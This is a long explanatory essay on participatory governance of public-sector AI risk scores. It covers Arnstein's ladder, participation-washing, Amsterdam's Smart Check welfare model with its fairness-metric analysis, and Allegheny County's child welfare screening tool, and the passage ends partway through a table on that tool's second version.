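# Consulting families, educators, clinicians and disabled people about AI systems, and what changes as a result

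## Who is consulted about an AI system, and what counts as influence

Participatory AI is the practice of involving people in the design or oversight of AI systems that they use or that others use on them. Welfare offices, child protection agencies, hospitals and schools rely on such systems for decisions that can greatly affect people. Often the system produces a risk score, a number computed from data about a person or case, which staff use to decide who gets scrutiny or help. Other systems describe images, talk to pupils or calculate a care budget. The organisations that build and buy these systems have involved outsiders in ways ranging from a single survey to seats on the body that makes the decision.

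Consultation and co-design differ most in who decides. Consultation means asking people for their views while keeping the decision. Co-design means making design decisions together with the people concerned, over repeated rounds. Practitioners use such words loosely. One researcher interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), by Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". In participatory design and democratic governance, the older traditions behind the field, participation means influencing decisions and not only being consulted, as Mushkani (2026) notes in *Voices in the Loop*.

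### People with little power to refuse

A stakeholder is anyone who uses an AI system, is affected by it, or speaks for such people. The term comes from writing on corporate strategy, where Freeman introduced it in 1984 and argued that a firm has obligations to a network of people. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes a wide definition, which includes everyone who can affect the firm's purpose or be affected by it, and a narrow one, which includes only those without whose support the firm would not exist. A welfare applicant easily meets the wide definition, but the narrow one is harder to meet because an agency can run a scoring system without applicants' support.

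A vulnerable group is made up of people who are at higher risk of harm from a system because of age, illness, disability, poverty or dependence on a service, and who have little power to refuse the system. *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Oxford University Press, 2024) counts 16 references to human vulnerability and definitions of 68 terms in the Act, but finds no definition of vulnerability. Article 5 treats vulnerability as a trait of the person, banning systems that exploit someone's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation" in ways likely to cause significant harm.

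Elsewhere the AI Act treats vulnerability as a relation between people and those with power over them. Under *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*, before the European Commission adds a use of AI to the high-risk list, it must consider how far people depend on the outcome, whether they can reasonably opt out, and whether there is an imbalance of power. *Recital 58* describes applicants for public benefits as "in a vulnerable position in relation to the responsible authorities". In *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, Galli and Novelli (2024) find that the law mostly treats vulnerability as a trait, and they call the relational view promising. The relational view fits scoring systems better. A healthy 30-year-old who has just lost a job belongs to no obvious vulnerable group, but may depend on one office and its software for the money to pay the rent.

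Many people are in this position, though estimates depend on what counts as AI. *Inescapable AI*, from the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, uses a broad definition and concludes that AI decides some basic aspect of life for essentially all 92 million low-income people in the United States. It counts 73 million of them in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and at least 72,000 children in child welfare agencies that use AI to predict neglect. These figures measure exposure to programmes in which AI plays some part, not the number of wrong decisions.

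People in these groups seldom choose the system. A claimant cannot take an unemployment claim to another office, and a parent under investigation cannot ask for a different child protection agency. Institutions also tend to buy the system before consulting these groups. Detroit's police department signed a contract for facial recognition software in 2017 without public input or council approval, according to Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*. Residents later fought the contract at council hearings, but the council renewed it.

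### Who speaks for whom

The people an organisation consults about an AI system know different things. If the software sets a disabled teenager's hours of home support, the teenager has lived experience, which is knowledge from having been through a situation oneself, and can tell welcome help from intrusion. The mother knows what the nights are like and what happens when no carer comes. The care worker is one of the frontline staff, who use such systems on or with the people affected, and will notice if the form has no place to record what they found on a visit. An occupational therapist brings professional expertise from many other cases. A disability organisation may have read appeals from people whose hours the agency cut.

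Each of them can misrepresent what the others want. The mother may ask for more supervised hours because she fears an accident or has to go to work, while her child would give up some safety for time alone. A doctor may put survival first when a patient would accept a slightly lower chance of survival for fewer days in hospital, and the doctor knows only the patients who come in. The care worker has an interest in keeping the form short. An advocacy organisation has members and a public position to maintain, and the people who depend most on the service may have the least time or health to join.

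Designers often use substitutes for the people they are designing for. Delgado and colleagues describe an education project in which educators played children to help design a robot's behaviour, and a health counselling bot whose designers hired actors to play patients. Technology companies have asked their own employees to represent the demographic groups they came from. These choices all rest on the assumption that a person in a related role, or with a similar background, can state someone else's preferences. Delgado and colleagues doubt this because communities are not uniform, and recruiting the people who are easiest to reach tends to leave out marginal members. One interviewee conceded that the team had begun "with the people we could easily contact", which left out those it most wanted to benefit.

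There are real reasons to use substitutes, since participants have jobs and illnesses and cannot attend every meeting. An interviewee who worked on social welfare said of children that "by law they're not capable of making decisions". Several interviewees thought that limited participation was at least better than none. Delgado and colleagues reply that it can be worse than none if it exploits the participants or crowds out a more serious process. As a modest remedy, Mushkani (2026) proposes in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* that any record of participation should state who took part as an intermediary, so that nobody later mistakes a facilitator's opinion for a resident's. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the child welfare agency scores families, Pandey and Saxena found staff, service providers, advocates and a judge among the "external stakeholders", but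 no affected families.

### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale of participation predates these AI systems. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme to improve poor neighbourhoods, and had seen officials call almost anything participation. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defines participation as the redistribution of power that lets people without it help to set goals and allocate money. Her ladder has eight rungs in three groups.

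| Rung | Group | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Residents govern a programme and negotiate the terms on which outsiders may change it |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Residents hold most of the seats, or a veto, over a particular plan |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Residents and officials share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone |
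| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Residents advise, and officials judge whether the advice is legitimate or feasible |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials invite opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings, with no assurance of heeding them |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Officials tell residents about plans and offer no channel for a reply |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Officials set out to cure residents of their supposed failings |
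| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Officials put residents on powerless committees to win their support |

Her example of the therapy rung is a Pennsylvania father whose baby died after a hospital sent the child home. He complained to a local anti-poverty board, which invited him to classes on child care. For the consultation rung, she describes officials in New Haven, Connecticut, who faced about 300 residents wanting to know why they had had no part in a funding proposal. The officials called for a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic, a vote that one observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

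Philadelphia's Model Cities programme was an example of partnership. City officials brought community leaders an application of more than 400 pages and asked them to endorse it. The leaders threatened a protest, won time to review it, and rewrote the section on participation. Their organisation obtained five of eleven seats on the policy committee, a veto over plans before they reached the city council, and more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for its own planners and organisers. Arnstein found a significant degree of power-sharing in about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities. In all but one, angry residents had forced the negotiation.

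Arnstein's ladder ranks participation by how far participants can insist on a result, not by the result itself. Her example from Denver, Colorado, is on the consultation rung even though the plan changed. Planners had assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. Residents answered that the shopkeepers overcharged but also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. The case counts as consultation because nothing obliged the planners to listen.

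Power does not guarantee a good plan. Arnstein quotes a consultancy's review of Model Cities in the north-eastern states, which found that citizens directly responsible for writing plans had too little time and independent technical help to produce anything but traditional proposals. The same shortage could easily weaken people who are given a vote on a statistical model they cannot test.

Arnstein acknowledged that her scheme treats the poor and the powerful as single blocs, though neither group is uniform. She also noted that real programmes might need 150 rungs rather than eight, and that a practice such as hiring residents can occur on any of the eight. A 1968 government study supports her first point. The residents who took part in Model Cities tended to come from the upwardly mobile working class, and their agreement probably did not reflect the views of the unemployed or the young.

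Ajmani and colleagues have since adapted the ladder to AI with three rungs, informedness, consent and agency, and hold that nobody can reach a higher rung without the lower ones. This is a problem for vulnerable groups, because they define consent as free of coercion, and a person who needs a benefit to eat can hardly give that. Yet Philadelphia's residents gained power over the city's plan without having consented to it.

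### Modes and dimensions

A single ladder also can't show that a project is open in some respects and closed in others. A school district might let teachers design the screens of a tutoring program but leave the choice of program to the head office. Delgado and colleagues built a framework that can show such differences, a grid based on their comparison of nine traditions, from participatory design to social choice theory, which combines people's rankings of options mathematically.

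One side of the grid lists four modes of participation. Organisers may consult people, for example by having them rank policies. They may include people in deliberation about options that experts have already defined, or collaborate with them on candidate designs. In the fullest mode, participants own the process and shape the procedure as well as the outcome. The other side lists four dimensions, phrased as questions.

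- Why is participation needed? Some organisers expect a better product, which can mean one closer to people's needs or simply one that brings more profit or legitimacy. Others think that people have a right to a say in what affects them.
- What is on the table? Participants may choose between fixed options, or they may help to define the problem.
- Who is involved? Organisers may pick people themselves, draw a random sample, or deliberately seek out marginal groups.
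- What form does it take? A poll records opinions as they are. A deliberation gives people information and time in which to change their minds.

Delgado and colleagues offer the grid as a description and do not claim that every project should end in ownership. The grid makes overstatement easier to spot, which matters because most of the 80 research projects they coded were near the consulting end.

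Presenting a system as participatory when the participants' input could not alter it, whether deliberately or carelessly, is usually called participation-washing. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns machine learning researchers against it and distinguishes participation as work, such as the unpaid labelling of images in a website's security check, from participation as consultation, which is short and episodic, and participation as justice, which requires long partnerships of mutual benefit. *TAIME Framework with MUVGs*, a poster by Kakalic, Mazumder and Singh, draws on 24 interviews with AI developers, specialists in participation and others. It uses a simpler test, under which washing occurs when the findings from engagement do not affect the design. That test is too strict, because designers may weigh an objection and reject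 it for a good reason, which is not washing if the objection could have succeeded.

### Four questions for any case

Cases from different fields can be compared by asking whom the organisation consulted, when it consulted them, what they could have changed, and which changes to the system can be traced through written records to what they said.

Descriptions of who was consulted should name roles, because "the community" can mean a room full of service providers. The timing of a consultation limits how much it can change. Before a purchase, an agency can still decide to buy nothing. While engineers are building a model, they can drop a variable or move the threshold at which a score triggers action. After launch, an organisation that has spent its budget will more readily rewrite the instructions to staff than change the system. Arnstein similarly observed that people who hear of a neighbourhood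 plan late have little chance to affect it.

The third question is what participants may influence, which could be details of the system, rules for its use, or whether it exists at all. People often answer a different question from the one on the agenda. At a Detroit council meeting in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty objected to the presence of facial recognition in the city, saying that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. A council member explained his vote for the contract by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council thereby treated a claim about racial injustice as one preference among several, which it could outvote.

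The last of the four questions, and the hardest to answer well, is about documented change, meaning a change to a system that written records link to something participants said. Minutes, version histories, published replies to comments and court judgments can all provide this link.

### The problem of attribution

Suppose a city is building a score to select benefit claims for investigation, and one variable is how often the claimant has moved house. In February, engineers test the variable, find that it adds almost nothing to accuracy, and list it for deletion. At a meeting in March, tenants explain that they move because landlords end short leases. In April the city removes the variable and credits the tenants.

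Whether the tenants changed the system depends on what the engineers would have done without the meeting, which the order of events cannot settle. Better evidence would be a dated note giving the reason for the deletion, or a record of what happened to the other variables on the list. If those stayed in, the meeting probably made the difference. A tenants' union can also have influence that no minutes record, because engineers who expect it to object may remove a variable before anyone meets. Even when a variable is deleted, the deletion may achieve little if another variable, such as the length of the current tenancy, carries much the same information.

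Mushkani examined the documentation of four participatory urban planning projects and found that it was mostly narrative, which makes it hard for an outsider to connect a particular contribution to a particular change. Mushkani proposes a "participation ledger", a machine-readable record that links each contribution to a change in the system and to a test of its effect. Developers would run the test before and after the change, and again on every later version. In the tenants' case, such a test would show whether frequent movers still received higher scores, and would detect the variable if it returned. It could not show what the engineers would otherwise have done. The ledger is still a design. Mushkani has checked that the data format works but has not yet carried out a planned evaluation in live deployments.

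Institutions are also biased in what they write down, and better records would not remove that bias. Pandey and Saxena read 22 documents on the Allegheny tool, Detroit's facial recognition and Oakland's surveillance rules. They concluded that official records tend to include input that fits their categories, such as attendance counts and comments on data security, and to leave out demands that an agency abandon a system. The two researchers interpreted the documents themselves and settled disagreements by discussion, and three cases chosen for their differences cannot show how common the pattern is. However, they used a helpful check, treating a claim as missing from the official record only where public testimony, an advocacy document or a paper by the community itself proved that somebody had made it.

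## Amsterdam's welfare screening model: advice to stop, and what the city changed

Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) was a machine learning model that Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. The city consulted benefit recipients, who advised it to stop. It removed some of the variables they objected to and went ahead, then stopped in November 2023 after a live trial. The project is unusually well documented because the city released code and documents when the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports asked for them in early 2023. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* is a technical analysis, and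 Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) is the city's own account.

### Earlier scandals

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public. In 2013 the national tax authority had introduced an algorithm to score parents who claimed childcare benefits for fraud risk. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), racial and ethnic discrimination was central to the algorithm's design from the start. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

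A second warning came from Rotterdam, which in 2017 began using a system from the consulting firm Accenture. The Pulitzer Center reported that the system gave everyone on welfare a risk score based on attributes such as age, gender and command of Dutch. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports found that it was biased against women, parents and non-native Dutch speakers, but had no data to check whether those groups had committed fraud more often. Rotterdam suspended the system. Amsterdam itself had used an older tool, the Fraud Scorecard, which counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

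Harry Bodaar, an Amsterdam welfare policy adviser and former social worker and fraud investigator, remembered that the department had visited every applicant's home until 2007. He wanted checks only on people who needed them. The stated aim, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much benefit has to pay it back.

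### How Smart Check worked

A caseworker reads every application for welfare in Amsterdam and sends the doubtful ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be delayed during the investigation. By Bodaar's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to make the first selection instead of the caseworker, flagging fewer applications and finding errors in a larger share of those it flagged. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

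The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate curve for each variable. The curve shows how much each value of the variable raises or lowers the score, and the model adds up these contributions. Staff can therefore see how much each variable contributed to an applicant's score, which many other machine learning models do not allow. The model learns the curves by boosting, which means taking many small steps that each correct some of the error left by earlier ones.

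Smart Check used 15 variables, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on for further investigation.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. City staff had labelled each application as "investigation-worthy" or not, and the city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. The cases were also unrepresentative, since more than half carried the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

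The risk for a flagged applicant was the investigation itself, since a flag did not mean rejection. Under the procedure described in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, one enforcement employee checked whether the flag was justified, another carried out the investigation, and a third employee, from the income department, decided on the benefit.

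### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council (*Participatieraad*) advised the city on work, participation and income, whether or not the city had asked. It had up to 15 members, who were benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. One of them, Anke van der Vliet, helped found the group Women on Welfare in the late 1970s. A group this small could not represent all of Amsterdam's welfare recipients, who numbered around 35,000 at the end of 2024, but it brought lived experience that the other bodies the city consulted could not.

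City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. They explained its purpose, data and variables, the analysis of bias, and how the assessment of applications would change. Van der Vliet recalled that members wanted to know whether it would help or harm them. Members were still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to end the experiment because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council took no further part after that.

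According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the council thought it discriminatory to treat age and other variables as signs of fraud. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The argument from proportion is that if 1,000 people apply and 30 of them commit fraud, the city would run the personal data of 970 others through a model to find the 30. The city's own figures are similar. If caseworkers flag about 70 people in 1,000 and more than half of the investigations find nothing, at most 35 cases remain. The city could reply that caseworkers already read all 1,000 applications, so the model would not have exposed anyone new to a check, and that the model looked for honest mistakes as well as fraud because mistakes can leave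 people in debt too. These replies weaken the argument from proportion, but they do not answer the council's other complaint, that the city had no democratic permission to score applicants in this way.

The development team responded to the council's advice by using fewer variables and dropping those that could introduce bias, including age. The city says it also took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly. But it kept its plan to run applications through a model trained on past investigations, and it did not cancel the pilot.

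The city and the journalists both attribute the removal of age to the council, so it counts as a documented change. How much difference the council made is less certain. In May 2022, two months after the council's letter, the City of Amsterdam published guidance for its own developers, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which lists age among the attributes on which discrimination is prohibited or highly undesirable. A team that followed the handbook might well have dropped age without the council's advice. The handbook also warns about variables that stand in for a deleted one, but the model kept applicants' total assets, which tend to grow with age.

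Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, joined the team only after the council had withdrawn. He doubted that any version would have satisfied its members, telling the journalists that "there was too much emotion in that group" about the benefit system and that they feared another scandal. He may be right that they would never have agreed, since they mainly objected to the project as a whole, which no choice of variables could have resolved. But that does not make the objection emotional, and the council's letter included reasons that the city could have answered.

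### Choosing a measure of fairness

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first model on applications from the previous eleven months. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were justified. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women.

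The city had analysed the caseworkers' own selections for comparison and found the opposite pattern. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly single out women and Dutch nationals.

"Wrongly flagged more often" can mean several things, and which meaning is used matters. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the city's original model.

| Measure | What it tells | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
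| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that it flags wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Share it flags among people with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Share of its flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

For every 1,000 applicants in each group, the model flags 346 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and 530 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants therefore face more flags and more wrong flags. But a flag is more likely to be wrong when the applicant is Dutch (40% against 33%). Applicants from either group could cite a correct figure to argue that the model discriminates against them.

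These measures differ because investigators judged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants' applications to merit a closer look. The figures imply about 597 in every 1,000 for non-Dutch applicants and 470 in every 1,000 for Dutch applicants. Both are far above the 7% that caseworkers normally flagged, so the example shows how the measures behave but doesn't indicate how many ordinary applicants the model would have flagged.

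If the city removed 40 wrong flags from the non-Dutch group and changed nothing else, both groups would have 137 wrong flags per 1,000 people, so their false positive shares would be equal. But 28% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants would be wrong, against 40% for Dutch applicants, roughly doubling the gap in the false discovery rate. The false positive rate would also still differ. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one, because the same 137 errors would be spread over fewer such applicants. As long as the groups differ in the share of applications that merit investigation, no model that makes such errors can equalise all of these measures.

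The difference between the groups may be partly an error. Sennay Ghebreab, director of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, which the city consulted, warned that a model trained on past investigations learns their biases. If investigators were quicker to find fault with migrants' paperwork, the training labels would overstate how many migrants' applications deserved scrutiny.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it reasoned that undeserved investigations harm people, so each group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it saw as a measure of the model's efficiency that neglects the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

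The handbook's decision tree, taken from the bias-audit project Aequitas, leads to the same answer. Developers first decide whether they care about who is selected or about errors. If they care about errors and the system may hurt people, they look at wrong flags, and if they are concerned with the whole group, they arrive at the false positive share. Before reaching that measure, though, they must decide whether they trust the labels. If they don't, they go to counterfactual fairness, which tests whether the decision would change if only the person's sensitive attribute were different. The city admitted that its labels were subjective, so whether to trust them deserved more attention than the final choice.

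City officials made these decisions. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt that officials were informing them rather than asking for a vote. The Participation Council's recorded advice covered variables, personal data and democratic control, but not the measure of fairness. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2025) argues that technologists in the public sector lack the authority to make such choices, and that how much disparity is acceptable should be decided through democratic politics.

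However, someone has to choose a measure before anyone can test a model. Politicians seldom debate error rates, but Amsterdam's did. In March 2024, members attended a technical session that covered how to determine bias, though the alderman had already ended the project.

### Reweighting, approval and opposition

The development team knew it would have to cancel the project if it could not correct the bias, so it changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labeled worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among cases without that label. This weakened the link the model could learn between traits common among migrants and the need for an investigation.

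The method worked on the city's chosen measure, leaving the two groups with almost the same share of wrong flags. Internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The city had corrected only for nationality, and the disadvantage grew for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants. The city could not have noticed this because its analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

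The bodies that approved the project while the city was building it included the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, which had a €35,000 contract. The city also assessed the project's impact on data protection and human rights. A data protection officer checks whether an organisation handles personal data lawfully, which does not settle whether the city should score welfare applicants at all.

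Hans de Zwart, a former head of the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, had advised the city informally on its AI systems for nearly two years when he saw the plan in February 2023. In a letter to officials, he argued that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to people who belong to more than one group, such as women with a migration background, and that correcting for this might still leave it unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. Such biases would be hard to detect because each subgroup contains fewer people. De Zwart acknowledged that the city had used every tool that specialists in responsible AI recommend, but he still thought the project was a bad idea because it used data about past behaviour to judge people whose behaviour nobody can predict.

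De Koning thought the same checks were a reason to continue. They had also measured the caseworkers' bias for the first time, and the reweighted model looked fairer than the caseworkers. This was a serious argument, but it depended on the test results also holding for new applicants.

### The live pilot

The trial took place in 2023, from April to August according to Openresearch.amsterdam and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

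According to Lighthouse Reports, the model flagged more applicants than the caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which is unsurprising in a model trained mainly on suspicious cases, and that raising it would have fixed the excess of flags. It found the reversal in bias harder to explain.

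The city's account, on Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It concludes that the pilot "yielded positive results" on the chosen measures.

Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on performance because it published its data and method, while the city's page gives no figures to support the improvement. However, the city ran Lighthouse Reports' tests on its own computers, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, and it could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. The model is also difficult to compare with the old method, because it replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot and nobody had a parallel set of their choices.

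The two accounts of the model's bias differ less than they seem to. If the model had flagged 15% of the 1,600 applications, half of them wrongly, it would have made 120 wrong flags. With equal numbers of men and women among the applicants, a 22% gap would mean that about 66 women and 54 men were wrongly flagged, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A reversal across several groups is still troubling, and "inconclusive" is a fair description of a result that could not show that the model was safe. De Koning said that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

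The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. It still includes claims, made before the pilot, that the model is fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics and better at selecting cases than the staff it was meant to assist.

### Who ended Smart Check

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city and its council to stop using the algorithm. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify that risk. Members of the project team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced that he had decided to stop. He later said that he would have found it very hard to defend a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised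 him.

The city council then reviewed the decision. The final evaluation must have been presented in February 2024. Openresearch.amsterdam dates the presentation to February 2023, but that was before the pilot began, and the same page dates the evaluation to the end of 2023. The parties GroenLinks and D66 asked for the technical session in March, and on 17 April the council agreed with the alderman. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, in addition to Deloitte's contract.

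Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in the development phase and notes that the city council's concerns matched those of the Participation Council. That match does not show that the Participation Council caused the city to end the pilot. After receiving the Participation Council's letter, the city continued for 20 months and used the model on real applicants. The alderman stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The team was already working under the condition that it had to do so in 2022, and the earlier scandals are enough to explain that condition. The Participation Council's objection did not depend on test results. It would have opposed even a perfectly unbiased model, because the model would still process everyone's data to find a small number of cases. Had the pilot gone well, the city would probably have kept Smart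 Check despite the objection.

The Participation Council's letter may have had some indirect effect, since its warning about discrimination would have made a doubtful result harder to defend in public. De Zwart's recommendation came only weeks before the decision and matches it more closely, since his first reason was the risk of unequal treatment. The Participation Council's role counts as placation on Arnstein's ladder, because it could advise but not decide.

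Stopping the model did not bring the fairness the council's members wanted. Applications went back to caseworkers whose selections, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. The caseworkers' bias did not surprise Van der Vliet, since the council had always said the existing system discriminated. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to deal with living costs, the burden of documenting every change in circumstances, and officials' distrust of claimants.

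De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Algorithms meant to help people can still put them at risk. Since 2022, for example, the Dutch benefits agency has used one to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit and to offer them personal support. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. In 2025 the national audit office warned that information from these parents could be used against them, because fraud staff could read the support workers' notes. The agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not registered it, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

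The Participation Council's position now has a more powerful advocate in Amnesty International. In June 2026, Amnesty called for a ban on all government algorithms that profile people by risk and urged public bodies to stop using them at once, van Trigt (2026) reported in the Dutch magazine *Binnenlands Bestuur*. The council can no longer press the point in Amsterdam because the city abolished it as of 2024, before publishing the account that praises its contribution.

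## Child welfare risk scores in Allegheny County and Saint Paul

Amsterdam had a standing council of benefit recipients, which advised the city to stop its welfare model. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, held meetings instead while preparing the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Since August 2016 this statistical model has scored families reported for possible child neglect, and county staff use the score to help decide whether to investigate. Officials in Saint Paul, Minnesota, planned to share data to predict which children would end up in the juvenile justice system. A coalition of advocacy groups, parents and educators stopped the plan in January 2019, before it went into operation.

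### How the Allegheny tool works

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report of child abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and the tool applies only to these. These reports made up 11,751 of the 15,768 received in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

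A call screener records the allegation, looks up the family's records and runs the tool. The tool draws on a county data warehouse that links 21 sources, including child protection files, jail bookings, and publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment. Version 1, which the county used until November 2018, weighted more than 100 variables by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For each child in the household, it estimated the chance that a court would place the child outside the home within two years if the county investigated, and the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if it did not. The tool turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score in the household.

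Suppose a neighbour reports that a mother leaves her two sons alone at night. The older boy scores 9 for placement and 17 for a new report, and the younger boy scores 14 and 11. The screener sees the highest score, 17. If either boy had scored 18 or more for placement, the tool would have marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, which a supervisor could still cancel by documenting a reason. Supervisors often did so. While Version 1 was in use, the county investigated 61% of the mandatory cases and 31% of those in the lowest band. Investigators and judges do not see the score, so a high number cannot directly influence their findings.

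The tool predicts placement as a proxy for abuse, which officials often cannot observe. The county considers placement reasonably independent of its own agency, because a judge decides after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. But the judge hears only the cases that the agency brings to court.

### Who came to the meetings

Allegheny County dates the project to 2014, when it asked for bids to build predictive analytics and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand. It had therefore decided from the outset to look for a predictive model. Six meetings were specifically about the project. At the first three, the county gathered feedback from what it calls key external stakeholders and funders. It then invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, to three open meetings about the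 work so far, the timetable and the results. The county says feedback from these meetings influenced the project throughout its development.

The county hired a consulting firm, Hornby Zeller Associates, to study the tool's introduction. Its report, *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), lists advocacy groups, service providers, court staff and "consumer groups" among the audience for presentations about the tool. People wanted to know whether the county would collect new data about families and whether the tool would entrench racial disparities. Presenters answered that the tool would use only data the county already held, and that it could leave less room for screeners' own biases. Most of those who attended found this encouraging. One remarked that the presentation had not changed in two years, which casts some doubt on whether feedback was reshaping the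 project throughout that time.

Four months after the launch, the firm interviewed a dozen people. Half worked in the county's child welfare office, and those from outside the county came from service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and the family court. One interviewee knew about the project because the county had asked her foundation to help pay for it. The judge supported the tool but admitted she could not examine the algorithm and was relying on the people who had presented it.

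Parents whom the county had investigated may have attended some of the meetings, since "consumers" in human services usually means people who receive services. But neither the county nor Hornby Zeller Associates says that the county sought out such parents or reports anything they proposed, and the firm lists none among its interviewees. The advocates and providers who attended were the nearest substitutes, and a provider may depend on the county for funding.

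### Who prompted the second version

If feedback shaped the tool, its effects are most likely to appear in Version 2, which replaced Version 1 at the end of November 2018. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published reasons for most of the changes.

| Change in Version 2 | Reason | Who prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer predicts new reports, only placement | High scores for new reports matched poorly with serious harm and with the cases that screeners thought needed investigating | Call screeners, and a check by the developers against hospital records |
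| The model takes the current allegation into account | Screeners had more confidence in a score that included it | Call screeners |
| The model no longer uses public benefits data | Current data no longer matched the older data behind the model | Analysts |
| The model uses far fewer behavioural health records | The data shifted over time, partly because the coding of diagnoses changed | Analysts |
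| The model uses birth records | The county had begun to receive them | Analysts |
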